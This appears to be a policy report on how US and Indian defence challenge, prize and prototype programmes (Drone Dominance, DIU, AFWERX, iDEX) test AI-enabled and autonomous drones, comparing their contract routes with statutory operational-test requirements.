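# Safety and testing requirements in defence AI challenge and prize programmes

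## What a defence challenge is and how military systems are normally tested

In a defence challenge programme, an armed force publishes a military problem, compares entries and offers money or orders to the best. The US Drone Dominance Program held one at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the late summer of 2026. Military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models of small attack drone from 19 companies, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The drones competed in two categories, long-range strike and close-quarters assault, and rivals within a category flew the same kinds of mission. Each firm's ranking set the size of its order. The rules, in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), projected 8,000 drones for first place in each category and 7,000 for second, falling to 4,000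 for fifth. At the fixed price of $4,500 for a long-range drone, first place was worth $36 million and fifth place $18 million, before munitions. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

A trial in which rival aircraft fly the same missions for a ranking is usually called a fly-off. It is used both to pick suppliers and to gather evidence on whether their products work, but these purposes need different amounts of proof. A judge can rank two drones by knowing only which did better that week, while a commander sending soldiers into combat with one has to know whether it is good enough, including in weather and terrain that the contest didn't cover. Test and evaluation is the process of measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. After the first Drone Dominance contest, in February 2026, the officials behind the programme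 wrote in a statement carried by DefenseScoop (2026) that the leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", and described it as a snapshot of how the invited firms had done on missions that soldiers had designed.

### Prizes, prototypes and orders

Challenges take three forms, which differ in what the winner receives. With a cash prize, the sponsor pays for a result and does not have to buy anything afterwards. In August 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, presented its Lift Challenge awards to drone teams it had judged partly on payload and performance. It then offered further research funding for small businesses and introductions to investors.

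In a funded prototype project, the sponsor pays a few chosen firms to build or adapt a system, tries it out and may then buy it. In the United States, the sponsor usually does this through a prototype agreement (legally, an "other transaction"), a contract made under section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code and outside the ordinary procurement rules. If the firm completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon may order production without a new competition.

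In a contest for orders, the buyer announces quantities and prices before anyone has won, and the best entrants go more or less straight to manufacture. S2MARTS uses the term "advanced market commitment" for the Drone Dominance version.

Real programmes combine these approaches. Drone Dominance ran a separate prize challenge for the munitions its drones carry, and its orders for thousands of aircraft are legally prototype agreements under section 4022. Such agreements can be large, and the programme's second phase alone had a budget of at least $300 million.

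Much of the American prototype work goes through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). It was founded in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces and has reported directly to the Secretary of Defense since April 2023. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, its then director, Beck (2024), counted 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion and put the rate at which prototypes had led to a production or service contract at 56%.

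AFWERX, founded in 2017, is the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force and a directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory. It pays small firms for feasibility studies and prototypes. Since 2019 it has awarded more than 10,400 contracts worth over $7.24 billion, according to Clouse in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*.

India's scheme is Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which the Prime Minister launched in 2018. The Defence Innovation Organisation runs it under the Ministry of Defence. iDEX sets challenges for start-ups, small firms and individual innovators, including 21 challenges on AI and machine learning and 16 on unmanned or autonomous systems.

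MeriTalk reports that the US Department of Defense has adopted "War Department" as a secondary title under a presidential executive order. Recent programme papers use "Department of War", while the statutes still use "Department of Defense". Both names refer to the same body.

### The ordinary sequence

A US weapon that does not come through a challenge normally undergoes several kinds of test before troops receive it in quantity. The definitions of developmental and operational testing below follow *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office.

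| Step | Question to settle | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Does the design work and meet its specification, and where are the faults? | Contractors and government testers; the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets policy |
| Operational test | Does it work in realistic conditions, in the hands of ordinary military users? | The service's own operational test agency; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees |
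| Safety approval | Is the weapon safe to store, carry, arm and fire? | The joint weapon safety review, an inter-service body of reviewers |
| Fielding decision | Should the force buy it in quantity and issue it? | The milestone decision authority, the official who approves each stage of the programme |

Alongside these tests, government testers run live-fire tests to check how well a system survives hits and how much damage its own weapons do. India's nearest equivalent to the operational test is the user trial, in which the armed service that may buy a prototype tests it.

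Developmental and operational tests differ mainly in who operates the system and how harsh the conditions are. A company's engineers may run a developmental test, repeat a failed run and change a part overnight. For an operational test, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires a system representative of what the factory will deliver, trained operators, and conditions that include extremes of climate and the threats the system is likely to face. Those threats include gunfire, cyber attack and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation and sensors). Drone Dominance has a similar division on a smaller scale, with company pilots flying the qualifying round and soldiers flying the final.

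The steps are less strictly ordered than a table suggests. Soldiers should not handle live warheads that nobody has cleared, so safety approval may have to come before the part of an operational test that uses them. S2MARTS therefore required each lethal payload to have joint safety approval, or an approved waiver, before the final contest, but not at the qualifier. Operational tests can also reveal hazards, and in a major programme DOT&E must make sure the programme manager hears of them in time to act.

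DOT&E is the one office in the sequence with no stake in the purchase. Its Director is a civilian appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Under section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and the Director may report views directly to the Secretary without anyone's permission. The Director may send observers to any operational test in the department and see all its records, but may only advise on developmental testing. The Secretary ordered cuts to the office in May 2025.

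GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Programme managers often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO argues that testing tends to expose business cases that were unrealistic from the start, and that these cause the delays. It favours involving testers from the outset, shortening cycles of test and repair, and consulting users throughout. A good challenge programme already does some of this. Soldiers fly the product within months, and firms fix what the soldiers disliked before the next round. It is less clear how much of the rest of the normal testing sequence a contest can replace.

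### What the law requires

Congress requires an independent operational test by law only for the largest programmes. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* (text current on 12 November 2026), bars a covered programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, meaning the small first batches, until its initial operational test is complete. The same rule applies to certain large subprogrammes and to the elements of the ballistic missile defence system.

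The section also says a good deal about what makes a test independent:

- DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding, before operational testing starts.
- Nobody whom the contractor employs may help to conduct the test, except in roles that the Pentagon intends contractor staff to fill in combat.
- A computer model, a simulation or a review of design documents does not count as an operational test by itself.
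- The Director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress must have that report before the final decision to go beyond low-rate production.

The law delays mass production but does not forbid earlier use. If the department decides to put a major system into operation before the final production decision, the Director reports "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Even under the strictest American rule, troops can therefore receive a weapon before the independent report on it.

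Most challenge winners never come near the cost threshold for a major defence programme. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, section 4201, counts a programme as major if the Secretary designates it as such or expects it to cost more than $1 billion in research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion in procurement, in 2024 dollars. Congress last amended the section in December 2025. It excludes anything on the rapid prototyping, rapid fielding or software pathways, which are quicker acquisition routes. The bar on production in section 4171 applies only where the weapon is a "major system", and the thresholds for that term have also risen. HKA, a consultancy, lists the new ones as $275 million for research and $1.3 billion for procurement, up from $115 million and $540 million.

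A first-place order for $36 million of drones is less than one per cent of the procurement threshold. Drone Dominance as a whole, at $1.1 billion over four phases, is about a quarter of the procurement threshold but roughly level with the research threshold. Whether it meets a threshold could therefore depend on which budget funds it and on whether the Pentagon treats a dozen firms' drones as one programme.

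Small projects are not entirely exempt from testing. DOT&E can designate a smaller programme as major for its own purposes, which makes the approved plan and the independent report mandatory. Department of Defense policy also requires operational testing for systems on any of its standard pathways, including the rapid ones. This is a weaker guarantee than a statute because the department can change its policy alone, and GAO reported in March 2026 that officials planned to revise the testing policies by the end of the year. A prototype agreement is also a type of contract, not a pathway, and a service can use one to give soldiers prototypes before deciding how, or whether, to adopt the system permanently. Until then, the challenge's own trial may be the only test the system undergoes.

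### Why AI is harder to test

A tester can learn a lot about a mechanical fuze from a few well-chosen trials. The physics is familiar, the parts don't change, and a fuze that works in severe frost and desert heat will almost certainly work on a mild day. Testers can't assume the same of software that has learned its behaviour from data. The US Department of Defense has a separate manual for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

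Autonomy and AI overlap but are not the same. Autonomy is the ability of a system to carry out a task with little or no input from an operator. A system can be autonomous in some functions and not others. For example, a drone may find its own way to a search area but wait for a human to choose the target. An autopilot that follows fixed waypoints is autonomous but uses no machine learning. Automatic target recognition, software that identifies possible targets in sensor data, usually relies on machine learning. S2MARTS listed target recognition among the features likely to distinguish a strong entry, along with the ability to continue a mission after losing the radio link.

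The behaviour of such software depends on its training data and the setting in which it is used. A recognition model trained mostly on pictures of trucks in summer daylight may score well on a sunny range and then miss the same truck at dusk, under a net, in the rain. Testers cannot check only the extremes and assume that the model works between them, because a learned model has no obvious extremes. The long-range mission in the Drone Dominance rules covered four classes of target, moving or stationary, by day, in low light and at night, and in rain, wind or heat. With fair weather as a fourth weather condition, that makes 96 combinations, not including jamming. By comparison, the sorties at Fort Carson averaged about 81 per model of drone.

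Software also changes after the test. The rules encouraged firms to improve their systems between the qualifier in June and the final in late summer, so a firm could have retrained its recognition model in July. Its June results would then have described an outdated version. Freezing the software would keep the evidence valid, but Beck, writing about Ukraine, argues that armed forces must be able to update some technologies within weeks or even days or see them become obsolete. The Department of Defense asks its testers to review whether later hardware or software changes have undermined data they had already accepted. That is sensible, but someone still has to judge which changes matter, and a small update to a learned model can change its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check.

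Operators and opponents also change their behaviour as a system is used. An operator whose drone has locked on to the right vehicle fifty times in a row will probably stop checking the lock, and may not notice if it next locks on to an ambulance. A short trial with fresh, attentive operators is unlikely to catch this, because the habit forms only with use. Opponents learn what the software looks for, then hide it or fake it.

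In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, so that the test includes some of the ingenuity of a real opponent. For the Fort Carson contest, Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* described plans for a counter-drone red team that would jam radio links and deny satellite navigation throughout the missions. Such a team can try only what its members think of and what the test range permits, and it has days to study a drone, whereas an enemy may have months.

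## Choosing a contract route in the United States: DIU and AFWERX

The contract determines who pays for red teams, test ranges and extra sorties, and when testing may stop. An American official who wants a prototype from a commercial firm has two commonly used routes. DIU publishes a military problem and signs prototype agreements with the companies whose proposals it selects. AFWERX works through the federal research programmes for small businesses, which begin with a feasibility study and lead to larger awards. Neither route has a standard test that every product must pass.

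### DIU: from the problem to the prototype

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), a standing solicitation, sets out DIU's procedure. The current version took effect on 13 March 2026 and replaced one from March 2020. DIU can post individual problems, which it calls areas of interest, on its website at any time. It words them more broadly than an ordinary government requirement so that companies can offer solutions officials had not thought of. However, a broad problem gives testers little to measure. A call for software that finds vehicles under trees will draw more ideas than a demand for 90% detection at two kilometres, but someone must eventually set a figure to test against.

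A company answers with a solution brief. DIU recommends at most five pages or fifteen slides, covering the technology, the company's finances and its plan for selling the product. The brief also states whether the product already exists commercially or still needs development. Reviewers assess whether the idea is relevant, novel, compelling, technically sound and feasible. They do not require test results or a safety certificate at this stage, although DIU can add technical criteria for a particular problem. They judge each brief on its own merits rather than against the others. DIU receives more briefs than it can fund, so a good one may still not advance.

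Companies that DIU invites back pitch in person or by video. They must provide a rough price, an outline schedule and a statement of any limits on the government's use of their intellectual property. DIU weighs these along with feasibility, novelty and the health of the business. It asks for a demonstration only if it said so when it posted the problem. Otherwise this stage consists only of the pitch, and DIU can choose a company for a drone project without seeing the drone fly.

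Intellectual property terms affect how thoroughly software can be tested. If a firm withholds its training data and the workings of its model, government testers can judge the software only by its behaviour. A pitch also stays valid for 180 days while DIU looks for funding, which is long enough for a firm to retrain its software and change the product.

The company commits to detail only in the full proposal, which sets out a technical approach, a statement of work, a list of deliverables, a schedule and a total price. DIU wants the proposal to cover "certifications, algorithms, and any engineering/software development methodologies", and "certifications" is the closest thing in the solicitation to a safety requirement. The company also lists what it needs from the government, such as facilities, equipment or data. This is where it would request a military test range or a library of infrared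 images. DIU's subject-matter experts assess the proposal, and outside advisers who have signed non-disclosure agreements may help at any stage. The company normally pays for all this work itself.

An agreements officer, the only official who can bind the government, then negotiates the terms. Almost everything about testing is still open, including the number of trials, their conditions, who runs them and what counts as a pass. DIU has separate Responsible AI Guidelines that can help a team plan its evaluation, but the solicitation does not make them a condition of award.

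Projects should generally last no more than 24 months. The two sides can change the work by mutual agreement, for example to adapt the product for a different mission or a new government customer. Test results from the original mission may then be of limited use, because a recognition model's success at finding boats in a harbour is little evidence that it can find trucks in a forest.

### Conditions on a prototype agreement

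Section 4022, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, sets conditions on who takes part and who approves the spending. In the text as amended to December 2024, a project must meet at least one of these:

- A non-traditional defence contractor or non-profit research institution plays a significant part. (Non-traditional means, roughly, a firm that has not done defence work under the government's full cost accounting rules in the past year.)
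- All the significant participants are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

Approval requirements get stricter as the expected cost rises. For a DIU project expected to cost more than $100 million, DIU's director must determine in writing that the project meets these conditions and that a prototype agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, the director must also find the agreement essential to critical national security objectives, and the defence committees of Congress must receive 30 days' notice. These spending controls require a more senior signature for a $400 million project than for a $40 million one, but the section does not require more testing.

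DIU also checks that the quantity is no larger than needed to prove that the product can be made or to judge its military usefulness. This limit can allow large quantities, as the Drone Dominance orders show.

### What counts as successful completion

Production work is usually worth far more than the prototype. Section 4022 lets the Pentagon award it without a new competition if officials used competitive procedures to choose the firms for the prototype project and those firms "successfully completed" it. The section does not define successful completion.

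DIU has supplied its own definition. The programme manager and the agreements officer must determine in writing that the work did one of the following:

- met the key technical goals of the project
- satisfied the success metrics in the agreement
- achieved a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies production

Any one of these grounds is enough, so a prototype that misses an agreed metric can still qualify if the two officials find another ground. They can also declare part of a project complete while the rest continues. For example, a drone's airframe could go into production while the firm is still working on its target recognition.

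Every agreement must state its conditions for successful completion, and in practice those conditions determine how much testing is done. Suppose DIU wants a drone that recognises armoured vehicles. One agreement might require the firm to deliver ten aircraft and make a single autonomous flight to the correct vehicle. Another might require soldiers to fly 200 missions, by day and night and under jamming, with no more than five wrong identifications. Success in either would make the firm equally eligible for a production award, but the first test could be over in an afternoon, while the second needs a range, trained operators, a jamming team and several weeks.

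Both the company and the officials have some reason to prefer an afternoon's test to a harder one. The company gains a chance at a production contract without having to compete against its rivals again. The officials gain another prototype that can lead to a production contract, the outcome DIU's then director used to measure its record. The troops who will use the product have the clearest interest in a hard test, but the procedure does not require their agreement, or that of DOT&E or a service's operational test agency.

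The original competition is a weak substitute for a test. DIU chose the company on a brief, a pitch and a proposal, and it judged the brief and the pitch without comparing them with other companies' submissions. That process satisfies the law but gives little evidence of whether the winning product performs better than the losing ones. DIU can get better evidence by funding several firms and testing their prototypes side by side, but this costs more.

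It can be reasonable to leave the criteria loose. At the start of a prototype project, nobody knows exactly what the product will be good for, and a rigid pass mark could disqualify a useful system for missing a figure that someone guessed eighteen months earlier. Successful completion also does not oblige the government to buy anything. A service can require more tests before it signs a production contract, or write them into the contract. For a production award above $100 million, a senior official (who may be DIU's director) must also make a written finding and notify Congress.

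A related provision of the U.S. Code is stricter. It lets a service's acquisition executive choose a weapon component or technology prototype for production without competition. It has a similar requirement for successful completion, but adds that a prototype of the system must have been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". This rules out production based on a laboratory result alone, but the bar is still low because one demonstration would be enough.

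A programme manager who wants a demanding test should write it into the agreement before anyone signs. The agreement should state the number of runs, the conditions, who operates the system and what happens if the firm changes its software partway through. Adding a requirement for, say, 200 missions is much harder after the prototype has flown well in a demonstration to a senior officer.

### Prizes as an alternative

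The Pentagon can also pay for results already achieved. Section 4025 of the U.S. Code, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, allows prizes for outstanding work in research, technology development and prototyping. The prize may be cash or, since 2021, a procurement contract or another agreement. As of November 2026, the Code includes DIU's director among the officials who may run such programmes. DIU's Orchestrator prize is one example.

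The sponsor must advertise widely and choose winners competitively. The law then treats the contest as a competitive procedure for contracting purposes, so a contract awarded as a prize needs no second competition. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve any contest that awards more than $1 million in cash or a prize worth more than $10 million. If the contest results in a contract or other agreement worth more than $10 million, the defence committees must receive notice within 15 days describing the winning work and its benefit to the military.

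An achievement can qualify for a prize if it has "the potential for application" to military missions. The section sets no minimum test and has no equivalent of the successful completion requirement, so the judging event has to provide whatever proof the sponsor wants. A prize is therefore a good way to find out whether something is possible, but a weaker basis for a large order unless the sponsor designs the contest as carefully as an acceptance test. The law also allows a sponsor to combine a prize with its other powers, for instance by using a cheap contest to find promising firms and then paying for proper trials under a prototype agreement.

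### AFWERX and the small-business phases

AFWERX usually starts with a company's product and looks for a military use. Its money comes mainly from two federal programmes, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), which reserve a share of each large agency's external research budget for small firms. An STTR project also needs a partner such as a university. The Pentagon's part of the two programmes was worth nearly $2.9 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026).

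A project normally passes through numbered phases. The sums and durations below for Phases I and II come from AFWERX's *Open Topic*, from early 2025.

Phase I is a three-month feasibility study that pays up to $75,000 under SBIR or $110,000 under STTR. The firm writes a preliminary and a final report, and looks for an Air Force unit that would use the product and a programme office that might buy it. To apply for Phase II, the firm needs both the unit and the office to sign a customer memorandum stating that they intend to work with it on bringing the technology into use. The memorandum shows interest but does not commit anyone to buy, and signing it requires no testing.

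Phase II pays for a prototype, up to $1.25 million under SBIR or $1.8 million under STTR, over up to 21 months. The firm works with an Air Force technical contact and delivers results at milestones. These milestones come from the schedule in the firm's proposal, so the firm initially proposes what it will have to show. A firm that has already done a feasibility study with other money can skip Phase I if it has a signed memorandum and can show technical merit.

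The firm may do most of the testing itself. The Department of War gives the example of PEMDAS Technologies & Innovations, which makes weather sensors for helicopters and drones and used SBIR money to develop and flight-test prototypes. This is ordinary developmental testing, which is useful but does not give a buyer independent evidence.

According to the National Academies, at least three reviewers from the Air Force and Space Force score each proposal on technical merit, commercial potential, defence need and the quality of the team. Past performance is not a major factor. This helps newcomers, but it also means that a firm whose last prototype failed its trials may start on equal terms with one whose prototype passed.

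Two further schemes offer larger awards to firms that have had a recent Phase II contract. Tactical Funding Increases range from $375,000 to $2 million and last up to 24 months, according to AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026). Strategic Funding Increases range from $3 million to $15 million and last up to 48 months. Both require matching money from a defence customer, private investors or both. This requirement tests demand, because someone other than AFWERX has to contribute. Investors and programme offices may examine the product closely first, but the match does not in itself show that the product works.

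Phase III covers any work, from further research to full production, that continues the earlier work with money from outside the two programmes. A firm cannot apply for it. AFWERX describes it as a "sole source authority", meaning that a contracting officer can make an award without competition because the firm has already won a Phase I or Phase II award competitively. Phase III awards have no cap on their value.

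The Phase III route is looser than DIU's in one respect. A follow-on under section 4022 depends on successful completion of a prototype, however the agreement defines it. A Phase III award only has to derive from, extend or complete the earlier work, which may have been just a three-month paper study. A sensible buyer would want much more proof than that, but the small-business programme doesn't require it. The demand for it would come from the buyer's own caution or from the rules on the acquisition pathway.

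### What GAO found about open topics

In June 2018 the Air Force began inviting firms to propose almost any technology with a possible military use. By the end of the 2020 fiscal year, these open topics had largely replaced its conventional ones, in which officials define the problem first. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) found that about 43% of the 1,001 firms that won open-topic awards had never held a federal contract, compared with 14% of the 771 that won conventional ones. It also found that the Air Force issued first-phase open awards 108 to 126 days faster on average than conventional ones.

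The speed advantage lasted, although it may have little to do with the breadth of the topics. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) reports that in the 2023 fiscal year the Air Force issued 98% of open-topic awards within the recommended 180 days, but only 36% of conventional awards. Pentagon officials attributed the difference to staffing. AFWERX sets aside periods when its contracting staff work only on open-topic awards, whereas the organisation that sponsored the topic handles conventional awards. Across the Department of Defense, open-topic proposals were less likely to succeed, with 16% leading to an award, compared with 24% of conventional ones.

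These figures don't measure whether the products work. GAO could not compare how often open and conventional topics led to sales, because the Phase III data were too limited and unreliable. Agencies also used the two labels inconsistently. At three agencies, more than a third of the solicitations labelled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones. GAO's evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that AFWERX became good at attracting new firms and paying them quickly.

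Open topics also make testing harder, because the Air Force may not have defined what the product is supposed to do. The National Academies found that open-topic proposals do not always match a known military gap, so they may have no natural partner to take them further. Without one, there may be nobody to decide what range, weather or error rate is acceptable. The review recommended that Congress allow open topics but stop requiring every agency to use them, mainly because the smaller agencies struggled with the volume and variety of proposals.

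### Autonomy Prime: fly-offs and a proving ground

One AFWERX programme makes flying central to how it selects companies. AFWERX's *Autonomy Prime* describes a series of challenges in which companies demonstrate or test their technology at a proving ground and compete for funding and later purchases. The programme aims to remove the obstacles to quick, affordable and repeated testing of autonomy in aircraft, and to move what works into established Air Force programmes.

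The first fly-off call was for alternative navigation systems, which let small drones find their position when satellite signals are missing or false. Firms could offer systems that used cameras, inertial sensors, radio timing signals, the Earth's magnetic field, the sun and stars, or some combination. Each fly-off is a separate competition for prototypes and possible fielding, under one standing solicitation that resembles DIU's.

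Unlike a pitch, a proving ground allows testers to fly rival systems on the same day over the same ground, and a firm to come back with a corrected version. AFWERX has since described a wider set-up, with low-cost drones as test beds, shared high-performance computing, a data pipeline and links to a digital test environment. With such equipment, testers could mount several firms' navigation software on the same type of aircraft and so judge the software separately from the drone.

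The choice of site still strongly affects the results. A camera-based system that navigates by roads and tree lines at the proving ground may fail over snow, open sea or a town flattened by shelling. A system that steers by the sun and stars works well over featureless terrain but poorly under cloud. A week of fine weather at one location would favour some of these techniques over others, regardless of their value in a war. AFWERX's public description of the programme gives no pass mark, minimum number of flights or results, so an outsider cannot tell how the judges accounted for site and weather.

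### The lapse, the renewal and focused topics

The legal authority for the small-business programmes expired on 1 October 2025 and was not renewed for more than six months. New activity stopped, but existing awards remained valid, according to a banner on a later version of AFWERX's *Autonomy Prime* page. Phase III awards could continue because they do not use the programmes' money.

Congress renewed the programmes in April 2026 until the end of September 2031. According to *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Cohen, Feldman and Stern, 2026), the new law has provisions on commercialisation, moving technology into use, awardee data and security review. The Pentagon soon had more than 90 topics open to bidders, ExecutiveGov reported, and set up a scheme called Accelerated Research for Transition to carry strong Phase II projects further.

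As part of the restart, AFWERX said in April 2026 that it was replacing the traditional open topic with the "focused open topic", in which officials name a gap in military capability and firms may propose any solution to it. It also expected to make larger awards and put more of its money into Phase II. The Strategic and Tactical Funding Increases did not change for the time being.

Focused topics look like an improvement for testing. Each names a gap that every entrant must address, so evaluators can compare products on the same job. AFWERX also said that programme offices supported all the topics then on offer, which gives a firm someone to ask about operating conditions before it builds anything. But a focused topic is only a research solicitation and does not reserve a test range or pay for an independent trial.

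AFWERX told applicants to watch for requirements under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a Pentagon scheme for checking how well contractors protect sensitive information. New solicitations can require a certain level under the scheme, which applicants could meet by assessing themselves until 10 November 2026. The certification covers the company's own networks and does not address whether an enemy could hack the drone.

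### Why so few projects reach procurement

The National Academies tried to trace 5,919 firms that won at least one Pentagon small-business award between 2012 and 2020. About 63% later received other federal money, and more than half of those received it from the Pentagon. Of the firms with further Pentagon funding, 85% got it for research and only 15% received procurement contracts. The firms collected more than four dollars in other defence contracts for every dollar of small-business award money, but the committee warned against treating this as a return on investment because the extra money was also government spending.

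These figures track firms rather than products, so a company that won an award for a drone sensor and later sold the Air Force something unrelated would still count as a success. They also miss cases where a large contractor bought the small firm or subcontracted with it for a component, so the true adoption rate could be higher. The review compared the award winners with more than 34,000 other firms doing federal research and found the winners about 20 percentage points more likely to contract with the Pentagon. The committee describes this as a correlation, and firms that are good at winning one kind of government money are probably good at winning others.

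The committee does not regard the low procurement figure as a failure in itself. Military products usually take a long time to mature, often with a prime contractor and "extended testing and evaluation", so a small firm doing more research may still be moving towards procurement. That is plausible, but the records are not sufficient to confirm it. The standard measure of progress is the technology readiness level, which runs from 1, for an idea, to 9, for something that has worked in actual use. NASA records this level at the start and end of its small-business projects, but the Pentagon does not do so systematically, so nobody can say how many of its Phase II prototypes reached a realistic trial. The review recommended that every applicant be required to supply the level, and that the Secretary commission a study of how to move more projects into procurement.

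Money is part of the explanation. The review cites an estimate that taking even a component from level 3 to level 6 costs about $20 million over five years. A Phase II award provides at most $1.8 million over 21 months. An SBIR Phase II award followed by the largest Strategic Funding Increase provides about $16 million over a little under six years, plus the partner's match, which is roughly the scale needed. Most firms never reach that level of funding, and a Phase II budget will seldom cover both a prototype and a serious test campaign.

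An official who already has a defined need, a budget and a unit willing to try the product will usually do better with DIU's route, because a single agreement can cover both the prototype and the tests used to decide on production. AFWERX suits an earlier stage, when the Air Force wants to know what small firms can offer and can accept that most of the projects will not progress.

| | DIU | AFWERX |
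|---|---|---|
| Money | No fixed ceiling; written approval above $100 million, and notice to Congress above $500 million | Phase I: up to $75,000, or $110,000 under STTR. Phase II: up to $1.25 million, or $1.8 million under STTR. Matched awards: $375,000 to $15 million |
| Time | Generally up to 24 months | Phase I: 3 months. Phase II: up to 21 months. Matched awards: up to 24 or 48 months |
| Proof required before a prototype award | Brief, pitch and proposal; a demonstration only if the posted problem calls for one | Feasibility study, written proposal and signed customer memorandum |
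| Proof required from the prototype | Whatever success criteria the agreement contains | Milestones from the schedule in the firm's proposal |
| Tester | Whoever the agreement names | Often the firm itself, with an Air Force technical contact; in Autonomy Prime, the firms fly at the proving ground |
| What may follow success | Production without a new competition | A matched award, or a Phase III contract without a new competition |

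## Choosing a contract route in India: iDEX grants and user trials

In India, several bodies divide the work that a single DIU agreement can cover. The Defence Innovation Organisation funds an iDEX prototype, the armed service that posed the problem tests it, and any order must follow the Ministry of Defence's procurement rules. Saxena (2026) reported that Vivek Virmani, iDEX's deputy director general, told small firms at a workshop in June 2026 that iDEX was "more like a facilitator" and left the decisions to others. For most of the scheme's history, a firm could finish its contract and collect the whole grant but still have no customer.

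### From problem statement to grant

If the Army wanted a small drone that finds vehicles under camouflage nets, it would describe the problem, specialists would refine the wording, and iDEX would publish it in a challenge round. An officer of the Army Design Bureau, which deals with industry on the Army's behalf, explained the next steps at the same workshop. His account is in *Demystifying Defence Procurement, iDEX, TPCR & Testing Procedures for MSMEs and Start-ups* (2026), a report by the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), which helped organise the event. The bureau and the directorates whose troops would use the drone would examine the proposals, and a high-powered committee would pick the winners. A challenge that once drew 20 to 25 proposals now routinely draws 50 to 60, and some have drawn more than 200, so iDEX asks applicants for a short summary first.

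Under *SPARK*, iDEX's framework for its grants, the committee looks for a prototype that could meet a defence need or an existing technology that the forces could use. A possible civilian market is optional. The criteria do not include a test result, so iDEX, like DIU, can choose a drone company without seeing its drone fly.

In an Open Challenge, the firm can define much of the problem itself. The founder of one drone start-up told Outlook Business (*Can iDEX Create India's First Defence Tech Unicorn?*) that his team spent almost a year doing this before building a prototype. They worked for six months with veterans who had experienced the problem and wrote a 13-page statement of it. This process is slow, but the statement gives testers something definite to measure.

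The main tracks have these grant ceilings (a crore is ten million rupees):

- Defence India Startup Challenge and Open Challenge: ₹1.5 crore
- iDEX Prime: ₹10 crore
- ADITI, for critical and advanced technologies: ₹25 crore

iDEX's official brochure, *A Runway for Innovations*, gives the lowest and highest figures. The Prime figure comes from Public Services Map's *Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX)*, an unofficial copy of the scheme's description. In June 2026 Virmani mentioned only two levels, ₹1.5 crore and ₹25 crore, so a new applicant should probably plan around those. The committee can exceed a limit in special cases.

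Firms pay about half the cost of a project themselves, so a drone project with the largest ordinary grant would have around ₹3 crore to spend, or about $330,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. That is about a quarter of the largest SBIR Phase II award, and it has to cover certification as well as the aircraft.

iDEX pays in instalments as the project passes six milestones. The work runs from validating the technology, through a laboratory prototype and system integration, to certification and finally user trials. *SPARK* requires payment "strictly on a milestone basis" but fixes no percentage for the trials. The amount at stake in a user trial therefore depends on how iDEX and the firm divide up the particular project. Because that trial comes last, iDEX will normally have paid for much of the work before soldiers judge the finished product.

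### Advisers who also assess

The armed forces assign each start-up a nodal officer, who guides the project from the military side. This can give a firm access that would be hard to buy. Skylark Labs' head of land systems told Outlook Business that, while developing a system to spot debris on runways, the company had unlimited use of an operational runway at a naval air station and constant feedback from the people who worked there.

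The arrangement depends heavily on the nodal officer. Another founder said that his Air Force project cleared two milestones smoothly, but that contact stopped after the third. The officer who had been driving it had moved to another post, and his successor was less interested. A change of nodal officer can end a project before the trial that would have shown whether the product works.

Each firm also has a partner incubator, an outside organisation that supports start-ups. According to iDEX (2024), the incubator's duties include mentoring the firm, helping iDEX set the milestones, giving the feedback iDEX needs to clear a technical milestone, and checking the firm's technical and financial position at each milestone. iDEX used to examine individual items of spending itself, but found this cumbersome and handed more of the oversight to the incubators.

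An incubator that has mentored a firm for a year has a conflict of interest when judging whether the firm's prototype has failed. iDEX reduces this risk somewhat, because the incubator only advises and the service runs the user trial. iDEX has also reviewed the incubators' quality and cut their number from 28 to 21. But the early milestones, when stopping a weak project would cost the least, depend a good deal on the judgement of an incubator that wants the firm to succeed.

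The Army adds a project facilitation team, which includes people from its quality assurance, maintenance and logistics organisations. The team helps refine the problem, plans the trials, supervises testing and helps write the formal military requirement. Involving an inspector from the first month should prevent expensive surprises. It also means that people who shaped the product help decide which tests it must pass.

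### What the trials cover

An Indian field trial has a technical part and a user part. In the technical trial, specialists check quality, ease of maintenance, protection of secret information and, for some products, resistance to bullets or blast. In the user trial, the service judges whether the product performs in operations and whether its intended users accept it. Either the directorate responsible for new capabilities or the one whose troops will use the product may run the user trial. For an iDEX product, both parts normally take place together as what the ministry calls a single-stage composite trial.

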